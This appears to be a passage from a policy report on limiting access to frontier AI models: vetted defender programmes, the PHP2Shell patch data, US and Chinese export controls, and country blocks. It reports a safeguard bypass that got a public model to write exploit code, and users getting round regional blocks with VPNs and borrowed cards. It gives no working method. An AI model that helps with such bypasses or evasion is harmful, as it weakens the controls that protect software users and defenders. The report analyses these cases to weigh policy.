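In Kano, a better model might have helped more. About 35% of GPT-4's suggestions would have moved a care plan further from the doctor's, and health workers were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good ones. People with the least training have the most to gain from advice but are the least able to spot errors in it, so they need a reliable model more than specialists do. Working in languages like Kinyarwanda is another reason to want a strong model. The largest gains may come from uses these trials didn't test, such as having a model run most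 of a routine consultation where there is no clinician. Those uses would require much more reliability than giving a second opinion does.

Almost all the measured gains would remain if developers withheld only a model's riskiest abilities. Tutoring maths doesn't require the ability to break into computer networks, and assisting in a clinic doesn't require knowledge of how to make a virus more contagious. Of the 5,609 questions from Rwandan health workers, 56 concerned the emergency response to epidemics, and even those were about looking after patients. A clumsy filter could block ordinary questions about infections or poisons, so developers should test their filters on questions like these, in local languages.

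Programming help is harder to separate from help with cyberattacks, because the skills that let a model find and fix a bug also help it find a flaw to attack. A cautious developer might therefore give a start-up in Bengaluru a noticeably worse programming assistant. A laboratory studying a local outbreak might also get a worse assistant for its research. These users would need vetted access to the full model.

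Blocking a whole country would do much more damage than delaying a new model or withholding its riskiest abilities. Penda, which sees more than 1,000 patients a day, runs AI Consult using a model on OpenAI's servers, so a block on Kenya would switch the tool off at once. Penda designed it to work with other models and could move to an open-weight one. But Penda would have to find servers, adjust the tool's warnings and recheck its advice, and a smaller clinic without its own technical staff might give up.

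## Does giving defenders the model first protect poorer countries?

Staged release gives vetted defenders a model early, in the hope that they will find flaws in important software, write fixes and get people to install them. If this works, many of the flaws that criminals could find with a similar model will be fixed before they have one. Poorer countries could benefit even if nobody there gets the model early, because they run much of the same software.

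### The reasoning behind a head start

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), called this head start an "adaptation buffer". She argues that although the best models cost more to train each year, matching a fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. Work that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming computer a couple of years later. Criminals who want to attack a power grid need only a model that is good enough for the task. A government that tried to keep such models from them permanently would have to watch more and more people, with less and less success.

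Many supporters of open models end their argument there, but Toner points out that the attacks would still come. She wants governments and companies to prepare during the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Some of that work uses the new models, for example to build better defensive software, but much of it doesn't, such as training the people who run water systems or planning how the economy would recover from a large attack. Developers can lengthen this period by holding back open release, which Toner supports for a limited time, and researchers can do so by spotting dangerous abilities sooner.

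Toner doesn't promise that the time will be enough. Someone might find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or the operators of critical systems might be unable to change quickly. Slow operators are a particular worry in lower-income countries. If adaptation depends on a society's capacity, as Bernardi and colleagues argue, the same six months allows less preparation in Kinshasa than in London.

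### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried a version of this in early April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners and kept it from the public. The partners ran the model over their own code, sorted through the findings with outside specialists, and shared their methods with each other. By 2 June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in more than 15 countries, including organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models this capable within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027) and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards.

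The 10,000 flaws are a poor measure of protection, because a flaw remains dangerous until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic called checking, reporting and fixing flaws the new bottleneck. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need tools like this. Glasswing had reached about 200 organisations, a fraction of one per cent of that number.

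On 2 June Anthropic also said that no developer it knew of had safeguards good enough for a general release. But by the end of the month it had released a public model, Claude Fable 5. The US government suspended both Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The latest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its help in areas such as hacking and biology. Mythos is for security teams and life scientists who have passed a check.

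The head start has become a lasting difference between users. Nurses and students in lower-income countries lose little, because they can use Fable. Security teams there can use it too, but they get more refusals until they pass the check.

### Daybreak

OpenAI launched its own programme, Daybreak, earlier in 2026. Daybreak Blue lets approved defenders use OpenAI's main models for common security work. Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks. By September about 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval.

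OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (3 September 2026) committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders with little money. The programme started with American water and electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks, charities and open-source maintainers, and planned to reach partner countries within weeks. OpenAI wants defenders to use it all within six months. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, so it won't pay for a technician to install the fixes.

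On 23 September OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government to protect civilian systems. Ukraine's national response team handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals and energy companies. OpenAI has also given its cyber models to NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. The order of access has followed American alliances from the start. UNN's *OpenAI presented a new AI-based cyber tool to the US government* reports that OpenAI gave early briefings to US agencies and members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

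### Who can pass the checks?

Ukraine, which the World Bank classes as upper-middle-income, is the only lower-income country these announcements name as having access. Anthropic said how many countries are in Glasswing but not which ones, so some of the others may be lower-income too. Nothing in either programme suggests that Ukraine was included because of its income. It is at war with Russia and has close ties to Washington, and Congo can't put itself in the same position.

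Individual applications offer another way in. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access, and all of them include Mythos:

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Individuals and organisations | Proof of identity or business registration; basic account security |
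| Red Team | Authorised test attacks | Organisations | Background checks, controlled devices, evidence of past work |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | Everything above, plus a review involving the US government |

The lowest level is fairly easy to reach. An individual needs a paid account, government photo ID and a phone with a camera. An organisation must also confirm that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, long-lived keys will be banned and logins will have to resist phishing. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, and the rules don't list eligible countries, so a researcher in Kampala could in principle get Mythos within a week.

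Red Team access is much harder for a young company to get. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been in business for at least a year, employ two testers with specialist certificates and show evidence of a recent job. These requirements are reasonable for someone who wants help writing attacks, but they favour countries that already have a security industry. OpenAI also warns companies that want to build on Daybreak that expressing interest doesn't guarantee access or a date.

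Approved security firms can apply for permission to use Claude on behalf of customers. This arrangement may help lower-income countries more than applications from individual organisations, because one approved firm in Lagos could check the systems of dozens of small banks that would never apply on their own.

Cost is a separate obstacle. The team in Kampala would pay $8 for every million tokens (fragments of text) that Mythos 5.2 reads and $40 for every million it writes. A water utility in Ohio can apply for OpenAI's subsidy, which is going first to poor organisations in a rich country.

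### Who benefits from a repair?

Countries outside both programmes still gain when a partner repairs software they use. More than 30 open-source projects have joined Patch the Planet, an OpenAI initiative that helps maintainers repair flaws. They include cURL, a tool for moving data between computers, and the programming language Python, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*. Poland's national response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software on MikroTik routers, which are popular with small internet providers in countries such as Brazil and Indonesia. MikroTik published repairs that any of those providers can install.

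Nobody in these programmes is likely to examine a hospital records system that a small company wrote for one Kenyan county. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most Glasswing partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is a sensible way to fill a limited number of places, but even software that served everyone in Kenya would reach far fewer people than that. Local software will get the same attention only if local defenders have the tools to examine it.

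Publishing a fix also helps attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Anyone who hasn't installed the fix is then in more danger than before. Whether an organisation that is slow to install fixes benefits overall depends on how likely attackers were to find the flaw on their own.

Suppose an organisation takes *L* months to install a repair. If defenders find the flaw first, the organisation is exposed for *L* months after they publish. If defenders don't look, attackers find the flaw with probability *p* and exploit it secretly for *s* months before a repair appears, so the expected exposure is *p*(*s* + *L*) months. The organisation is better off if defenders look first when *L* is less than *ps*/(1 − *p*).

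If *s* is two months and *p* is 50%, early repairs help organisations that install them within two months. If *p* is 80% instead, they help organisations that take up to eight months. Early repairs leave an organisation that never updates worse off, unless attackers were certain to find the flaw anyway. As capable models spread, *p* rises, and early repairs become more beneficial even for slow organisations.

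This sum gives every month of exposure equal weight, although the danger varies. Attackers often save a secret flaw for valuable targets but scan the whole internet for a published one, so the real balance is less favourable to slow organisations. However, many published flaws are never exploited.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Roughly 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers fixed two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a server without logging in. They warned in their *News Archive* (2026) that every PHP installation answering web requests was at risk.

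The Japanese technology site @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026) summarises the PHP Foundation's account of what happened. A developer noticed signs of one flaw in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit it, and the maintainers couldn't agree on a fix. On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently identified the same cause. Claude Mythos and Daybreak Red then helped check reports and reproduce attacks, while people judged the reports and chose the fixes.

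Vetted access therefore did some good here. But PHP's maintainers spent nearly all of the ten weeks between the report and the release preparing the fix, and website owners got almost no head start. The maintainers had few people who could speed up the work. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), the PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

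The release also went badly. The flaws' reference numbers leaked a day early, and Calif accidentally published a video of its attack. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* reports that another company released repaired software more than six hours too soon, which let attackers study the changes. Amazon had recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, but it doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, saw tens of thousands of attempts within 45 minutes of the announcement and millions soon afterwards.

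The best data on repairs come from IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't*. IPinfo followed 87,865 websites that ran fairly recent versions of PHP and hadn't shown a repaired version by 22 October. It separately checked 265,141 websites on older versions.

| Websites | Repaired after two days | Repaired after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| On selected hosts that update PHP for customers | 95.6% | 96.4% |
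| On cloud servers that owners update themselves | 12.5% | 22.7% |
| On PHP 8.1 or older | not given | 2.8% |

These figures are all minimums, because some systems install a fix without changing the version number that outsiders can see. Even so, the first two rows differ greatly. A shop in Nairobi whose host updates PHP was probably safe within two days, while a German firm that runs its own server may still be exposed.

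Old software is the larger problem. The maintainers published ready-made fixes only for PHP 8.2 and later. For versions 7.4 to 8.1 they provided source code that someone had to build in by hand, but nothing for anything older. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* reports that about 24 million of the 43 million services showing their version ran PHP 8.1 or older. Upgrading can break a website, so a ministry with a ten-year-old portal may need a programmer as well as a technician.

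### Did poorer countries repair PHP more slowly?

There don't seem to be good figures on repair rates in individual lower-income countries. The security company Censys scans the internet for vulnerable servers, but news reports of its results concentrate on rich countries. Figures in Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) imply that after nearly a week, about 24% of American services whose version was visible were running a repaired version, compared with 26% worldwide. In France the share was about 20% by 30 October, according to Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026). So even services in rich countries were not always repaired quickly.

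These counts also group servers by the country they are in. Many African organisations rent servers in Europe or the US, so their failures to update would count against Germany or the US. To learn whether Kenyan organisations update more slowly, someone would have to sort websites by owner instead of location.

There are signs that poorer countries may be slower to fix security flaws and less likely to be warned about them. Africtelegraph's *PHP2Shell* reports that a significant share of the low-cost hosting sold in Africa still runs PHP 5 or 7, often to keep old business software working. It adds that two major flaws, in 2021 and 2023, were repaired more slowly on African systems than the world average, but gives no numbers. In a presentation, Shadowserver (2024), a non-profit that sends free daily alerts about exposed systems, put its coverage at 63% of networks in Europe, 42% in Africa,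 35% in South America and 29% in Asia.

However, ITWeb's *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* reports the security company Check Point's finding that the flaws had affected a smaller share of organisations in Africa (4%) than in Europe (14%), with 7% in Kenya and 2% in South Africa. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *PHP2Shell* (2026) gives Check Point's figures for India (14%), Thailand (17%) and Hungary (38%). These figures probably reflect where attackers tried to get in, so they don't show who had installed the repair. "Affected" can hardly mean that the attackers succeeded, because that would make one organisation in ten worldwide a victim.

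ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins as of three weeks after the release. The attack was difficult because it had to fit the exact version of PHP on each server. More break-ins followed, including some through security equipment made by Check Point and Palo Alto Networks. There was no worldwide disaster, although Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reported on 19 November that more than half of some 50 million exposed servers still lacked the repair.

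That was partly luck, and the next flaw may be easier to exploit. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that PHP's maintainers fixed 18 more flaws on the same day, seven of them critical. Across all software, the main American database listed more than 17,000 new flaws a month in October and November, about four times the 2025 average. A hospital with one technician can perhaps manage an emergency update every few months, but not every week. Paying hosts to update more of these systems automatically might protect such a hospital better than giving it Mythos.

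### The case for gating, and two objections

In the security industry, "gating" means that a developer limits a model's hacking abilities to vetted users. In Help Net Security's interview *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo criticizes the practice but first makes the best case for it. A capable model lets anyone draw on years of expertise by asking it questions. Elite government hackers hardly need it, but many less skilled people could use it to carry out sophisticated attacks. Gating won't stop the most determined of them, but it makes attacks slower and more expensive, which gives defenders more time.

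A gate that keeps out ordinary criminals could therefore protect a savings group in Kinshasa even if it does nothing to stop Russian intelligence.

Baloo objects that defenders need the same abilities. They can't tell which of a thousand flaws to repair first without knowing how an attacker would use each one. She thinks policymakers wrongly assume the two sides start out level, when defenders are short of time, people and tools, and attackers don't have to wait for purchases to be approved. She recalls that American export controls on encryption in the 1990s mostly delayed defenders. A small public body, unlike a large bank, can't make up for a missing tool by hiring people. Baloo has a commercial interest because her company, Aisle, uses AI to find and repair flaws, but her point about small organisations is persuasive and applies more strongly in lower-income countries.

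The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) goes further in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. He argues that attackers avoid hosted models, where a company can ban them, and use altered open-weight ones instead. He adds that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. He would therefore make the full abilities of hosted models widely available, while monitoring for abuse and responding to it quickly. He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, because he thinks relying on Chinese ones is the greater danger.

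Saxe is probably wrong that serious attackers stay away from hosted models. The espionage hackers and the Yemeni missile cell in Anthropic's misuse report both used Claude, although Anthropic was watching for abuse. These cases show that some attackers valued a hosted model enough to risk discovery, though they can't show what most attackers use.

His other evidence is that AI hadn't caused a crisis by July 2026. The small number of confirmed PHP break-ins fits that view. But companies had been restricting their most capable cyber models since April, and we should also expect no crisis if gating works.

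Wider access would also add to the repair problem, because more people would find flaws and report them to the same few maintainers. It would do so unless the model also helped maintainers write and test repairs. PHP's security team published 15 flaws between July and October, and also had to deal with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

The disagreement is narrower than it was in the summer. Anyone with a paid account can now use Anthropic's public models to review code and repair known flaws, and can apply for further access and expect a decision in two days. A quick, cheap check answers much of Baloo's objection, but it doesn't help defenders who can't pay, can't meet the security requirements or have never heard of the programme. Those problems are probably most common in poorer countries.

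### What evidence would settle it?

Saxe's argument depends on which models attackers use. Police and companies that investigate cyberattacks could check this by recording the models they find on seized computers and in attackers' logs. If nearly all serious attackers already use altered open-weight models, gating hosted ones achieves little. If many attackers keep trying to get into hosted models, or attack less effectively after a company bans them, gating is hindering some attacks.

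The release of an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview will provide another test. A sharp rise in successful attacks soon afterwards would suggest that restricting access had delayed them. If attacks didn't rise, either the restriction had made no difference or defenders had used the extra time to repair their systems. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by comparing organisations that had made repairs with similar ones that hadn't. If both groups fared equally well, it would be hard to credit the repairs for the absence of a rise.

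Baloo's argument depends on whom the checks keep out. Anthropic and OpenAI could help show this by publishing each country's waiting times and numbers of applications and refusals. The number of applications matters because a low refusal rate in Nigeria, for example, wouldn't mean much if only five organisations there had applied.

Neither set of figures would show whether access makes an organisation safer. OpenAI could test this as it extends its subsidy to partner countries. If more organisations qualify than it can support at once, it could choose the first group by lottery and, six months later, compare how many serious flaws remain open in that group and among those not chosen. The trial should include hospitals and small banks in lower-income countries, and some of them should get a paid technician as well as the model, since the PHP figures suggest they may need the technician more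 than the model.

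## What happens when access is limited by country or nationality?

Governments have also limited access based on where people live or which passport they hold, regardless of how they planned to use the technology. The oldest case is American encryption policy in the 1990s. The US tried something similar with AI in January 2025 and again in June 2026, and China published draft export controls in October 2026. These rules are the best available evidence on how a regional restriction would work, although neither government was trying to protect poorer countries from misuse.

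### Encryption in the 1990s

In the early 1990s the US classed strong encryption as a munition under the Arms Export Control Act, so companies needed a licence to sell it to almost any foreign customer. The government wanted its intelligence agencies to still be able to read foreign messages. In a 2026 commentary for the Atlantic Council, Yasmine Abdillahi describes the result as a two-tier world, in which American companies sold deliberately weakened products abroad or gave up on foreign markets.

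Web browsers for Americans could use 128-bit keys, while the export versions effectively used 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker had 2^88 times as many to try against the American version. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, took eight days and about 120 workstations to decrypt a message from the export version of Netscape's browser. A company in Nairobi that relied on such a browser was poorly protected, even though nobody suspected it of wrongdoing.

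According to Abdillahi, the controls ended because open-source alternatives made them hard to enforce, European countries pushed back together, and American companies were losing business. Supporters of the encryption program PGP, for example, got around the controls by exporting its source code as printed books, which the rules didn't cover, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages to recover the code. In January 2000 the US let companies export strong encryption to most buyers. Abdillahi writes that the EU had secured looser rules for its members first, and that African countries benefited later from a change they had little part in.

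The weak versions remained in use after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers showed that many web servers, including some belonging to the US government, still accepted export-grade keys, and that attackers could use this to break supposedly secure connections.

This history is better evidence about enforcement than about whether AI controls are worthwhile. Encryption mainly protects its user, but a model that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders. Encryption programs were also easier to copy, since anyone with the source code could do it, while copying a hosted model requires getting its weights.

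### The 2025 diffusion framework

On 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule covering advanced chips and the weights of the most capable closed models. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the rule's purpose as reducing the risks from uncontrolled spread of the most advanced models and the largest computing clusters.

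The framework sorted the world into three groups:

| Group | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | Britain, Germany, Japan | Mostly without a licence |
| Most other countries | India, Brazil, Kenya, Poland, Switzerland | By licence, up to a national limit, with exceptions for small orders and approved data centres |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Democratic Republic of Congo, Haiti | US normally refuses licences |

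All 18 allies were rich, so every lower-income country fell into one of the other two groups. The national limit was equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips over three years. Kenya would probably never have come near it. The limit mattered more to India and Brazil, because both had companies and ministries that wanted to train large models at home.

The rule also required a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing a million billion useful operations a second, would need about four months for that. The requirement did not apply to answering questions from abroad, so a clinic in Nairobi could have kept using a hosted model. But a developer that wanted to run such a model on servers in Lagos might have needed a licence.

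The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains that the framework exempted models with published weights. The exemption is understandable because a published file has no single exporter for the government to license. It also means that the control on weights would have served no purpose wherever an open-weight model was about as good as a controlled one.

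Companies never had to comply with most of the framework. It took legal effect at once, but its main requirements were to start on 15 May 2025, and two days earlier BIS said that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS announced no replacement and kept its older controls on chips for China and most of the Middle East. The framework therefore shows where one government would have placed lower-income countries, but it provides no evidence on how country tiers affect them.

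### What replaced it

For the next eighteen months the US adjusted its chip controls piece by piece. In January 2026 it began reviewing some chip sales to China case by case instead of normally refusing them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Dropping the framework had also made it easier for Chinese companies to get chips through their foreign offices. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the Commerce Department moved to stop this after about a year, and that nobody knew how many chips the companies had obtained this way.

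A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that it formally abolishes the framework, including the country tiers and the control on model weights. Instead, data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence to rent out computing power from advanced US chips to a company based in a restricted country, if the amount exceeds the equivalent of about 760 H100s.

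Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the main aim as stopping Chinese companies from renting American computing power in third countries. But the restricted countries are those under a US arms embargo, and nearly all are lower-income, including the Democratic Republic of Congo, Haiti, South Sudan, Yemen and Zimbabwe. Few Congolese companies will ever want to rent 760 H100s, and a team can adapt a small open-weight model with far fewer. Buying chips is harder. The US still normally refuses licences for direct sales to these countries, so a policy written with China in mind would hinder a university in Kinshasa that wanted its own cluster of top Nvidia chips.

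The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore and four lower-income countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil), because the US fears that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with headquarters in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports, so an American cloud company can expand in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian one. This makes Brazil more dependent on foreign suppliers, though it doesn't stop anyone there from using AI models.

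BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some data centres already serving restricted customers have until 17 February to get permission to continue.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls it the first known use of US export controls on a specific frontier model.

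The order restricted access by nationality, not location, so it covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the US. An American in Nairobi could lawfully have kept using Fable, but a Kenyan engineer visiting Boston could not.

The government cited national security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details, but the company understood that officials were worried about a way round Fable's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* gives a second reported reason, that unauthorised people had got into restricted models.

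Anthropic then tested whether the bypass gave anyone a new ability. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order withheld only what a foreign attacker could get elsewhere.

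Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, Americans included, because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality at login. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which affected users everywhere, including the start-ups that had done nothing wrong.

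Siglia, a South African start-up that builds digital products for companies, had 275 AI agents at work when access was suddenly cut off. Its technical co-founder, Dewald van Staden, told TechCentral that he had spent that Friday deploying new agents that ran on Fable, and found on Sunday morning that all the agents had stopped. TechCentral gives no figure for the loss. Siglia could have moved its agents to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had kept available, so the lasting loss was probably the difference between the two models plus the work of switching.

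Americans lost Fable too, so TechCentral is wrong about that model when it presents the suspension as American developers keeping tools that Africans had lost. Some American organisations did, however, get Mythos back sooner than foreign ones. The order applied to Germans and Canadians just as it did to South Africans, so it wasn't aimed at poor countries, and Abdillahi makes the same point in her Atlantic Council commentary. She worries that African institutions have less to fall back on when a foreign government cuts them off.

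The freeze could also have lasted longer. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* reports that investors warned the freeze was giving Chinese open-weight developers time to catch up. The freeze lasted less than three weeks, which is too short to test that warning. But Van Staden's experience is a good reason for a firm to keep a second model ready, and the obvious choice is an open-weight model, which no government can switch off.

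### China's draft controls

Many of those second models are Chinese, so China's proposed export controls may matter more to lower-income countries than the June order did. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue. The draft would ban the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), 23 of the 40 concern AI.

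ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that developers would need a licence to export a large model's weights and core technology if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on some measure such as performance or use. By late October no Chinese model was thought to have reached the training threshold, but four had reached the parameter threshold. The ranking test is the vaguest and could cover much smaller models.

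China's draft AI export controls apply to exports in general and don't sort foreign countries into tiers. In *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the state newspaper Global Times says the ministry's reason is to prevent misuse, including by non-state groups that might attack critical infrastructure. The case for caution is based on a similar worry. ChinaTalk thinks the draft is also meant to protect Chinese companies' intellectual property.

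Open-source technology that is already public would be exempt. A Ugandan team that has built on Qwen 3 could keep using it, and people abroad could still reach Chinese models through apps and websites. For new open releases, the ministry promises "automatic licensing". Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, finds no precedent for automatic licensing of technology exports. For goods, automatic licences usually take ten working days. A two-week delay would hardly matter to a start-up in Bengaluru, but the ministry could later use the same procedure to hold back a model for much longer.

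Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. So the interim system hasn't stopped open releases. According to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, the immediate problem for Indian businesses is that they can't assume future models will arrive on the same terms.

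Some Chinese developers have become more cautious anyway. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models, and that Alibaba did not release the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. The draft probably doesn't explain all of this, since Alibaba had kept some of its largest models closed before, and companies that sell access have commercial reasons to do so. If the trend continues, though, lower-income countries will lose the best open models even if no government names those countries in a rule. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion parameters, all of which would need a licence under the draft.

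### The developers' own lists

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access by country, and each publishes a list of the countries it serves. In 2025 both lists left out China, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Russia, all of them lower-income countries except Russia. The lists differed on some countries, such as Afghanistan, which OpenAI served and Anthropic did not.

US sanctions explain the lack of access in Iran, North Korea and Cuba, but the two companies chose not to sell in China. Anthropic cited legal, regulatory and security risks, and in September 2025 it extended its ban to firms anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by companies from unsupported countries. It argued that Chinese law could force such firms to share data or help the intelligence services. Neither company gave a country's poverty or weak defences as its reason.

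These lists have restricted access by region for years, and determined users have got around them. The two units tied to Iran's security forces in Anthropic's misuse report were using Claude even though Anthropic doesn't serve Iran. VOA reports that in September 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese developers, including Z.AI and Moonshot, of using Claude's answers without permission to improve their own models. OpenAI linked part of a similar effort to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot denies that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from copying. These cases show that a state agency or a large company can get around the lists, but they can't show that the lists are useless, because nobody knows how many other people tried and failed.

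### Why a block mostly stops the wrong people

Developers usually judge a user's location from their IP address, phone number and payment card. Users can hide the address with a virtual private network and get a number and card from a contact abroad. Nationality is even harder to check because an ordinary login doesn't reveal it. Developers could require passports, as some vetting programmes for defenders now do. But roughly 800 million people, most of them in lower-income countries, have no official identity document, so a universal check would shut out many people the rule was not meant to cover.

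Greenberg Traurig points out that many people use a model through their employer's software or an automated agent. A developer that receives requests from a company in Frankfurt can't tell whether the user is a German in its office or a contractor in Tehran. To obey a nationality rule, every business customer would have to check the nationality of its own staff.

Blocking a country stops honest users more easily than criminals. A Kenyan clinic chain won't breach its contract by sending patients' records through a disguised connection, but a fraudster will use one. Suppose a country has 10,000 users of a hosted model, ten of them criminals, and a block stops 90% of the ordinary users but only two of the criminals. About 9,000 people lose the model, so the block does more good than harm only if each criminal it stops would, on average, have done more damage than the model does good for 4,500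 people.

These numbers are invented, but the ratio would have to be very different to justify a block aimed at everyday fraud. Someone close to making a biological weapon could do enough damage to change the ratio that much. But that person might live in a country that isn't blocked, so withholding the relevant abilities from users everywhere would be a better safeguard.

The two criminals the block stops may switch to an open-weight model. Ding and Anderson report that hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Developers can't monitor downloaded models, so a regional block can leave the authorities knowing less about misuse while hardly reducing it.

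Ordinary users who switch to open-weight models may get a less carefully tested product. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's standards for testing risks specific to open weights, and most met none.

### When imperfect controls buy time

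Supporters of controls can accept nearly all of this. They reply, as supporters of gating do, that even if the most determined attackers get round controls, the controls still hinder the rest and gain time.

In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) argues that people try to acquire an ability when it is worth more to them than it costs. As Toner also argues, that cost tends to fall, so over time more people find the ability worth acquiring. A control temporarily raises the cost.

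The delay depends on how much the control adds to the cost and how fast costs are falling. If the cost halves every *h* months and a control multiplies it by *k*, a given group has to wait *h* × log₂(*k*) months longer. If costs halve every six months, a control that doubles the cost delays the group by six months, and one that raises it tenfold delays the group by about 20 months. But a disguised connection and a borrowed card might add $50 to a job that costs $10,000, which would delay the group by roughly one day.

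Criminals also choose the easiest route open to them, so a control can't make an attack harder than it would be with the best substitute. If Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable, the June suspension of Fable made attacks almost no harder. Blocking a hosted model that was well ahead of every open-weight one would do more, at least against people who couldn't evade the block. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models were about four to seven months behind in hacking ability, so the benefit would last about that long.

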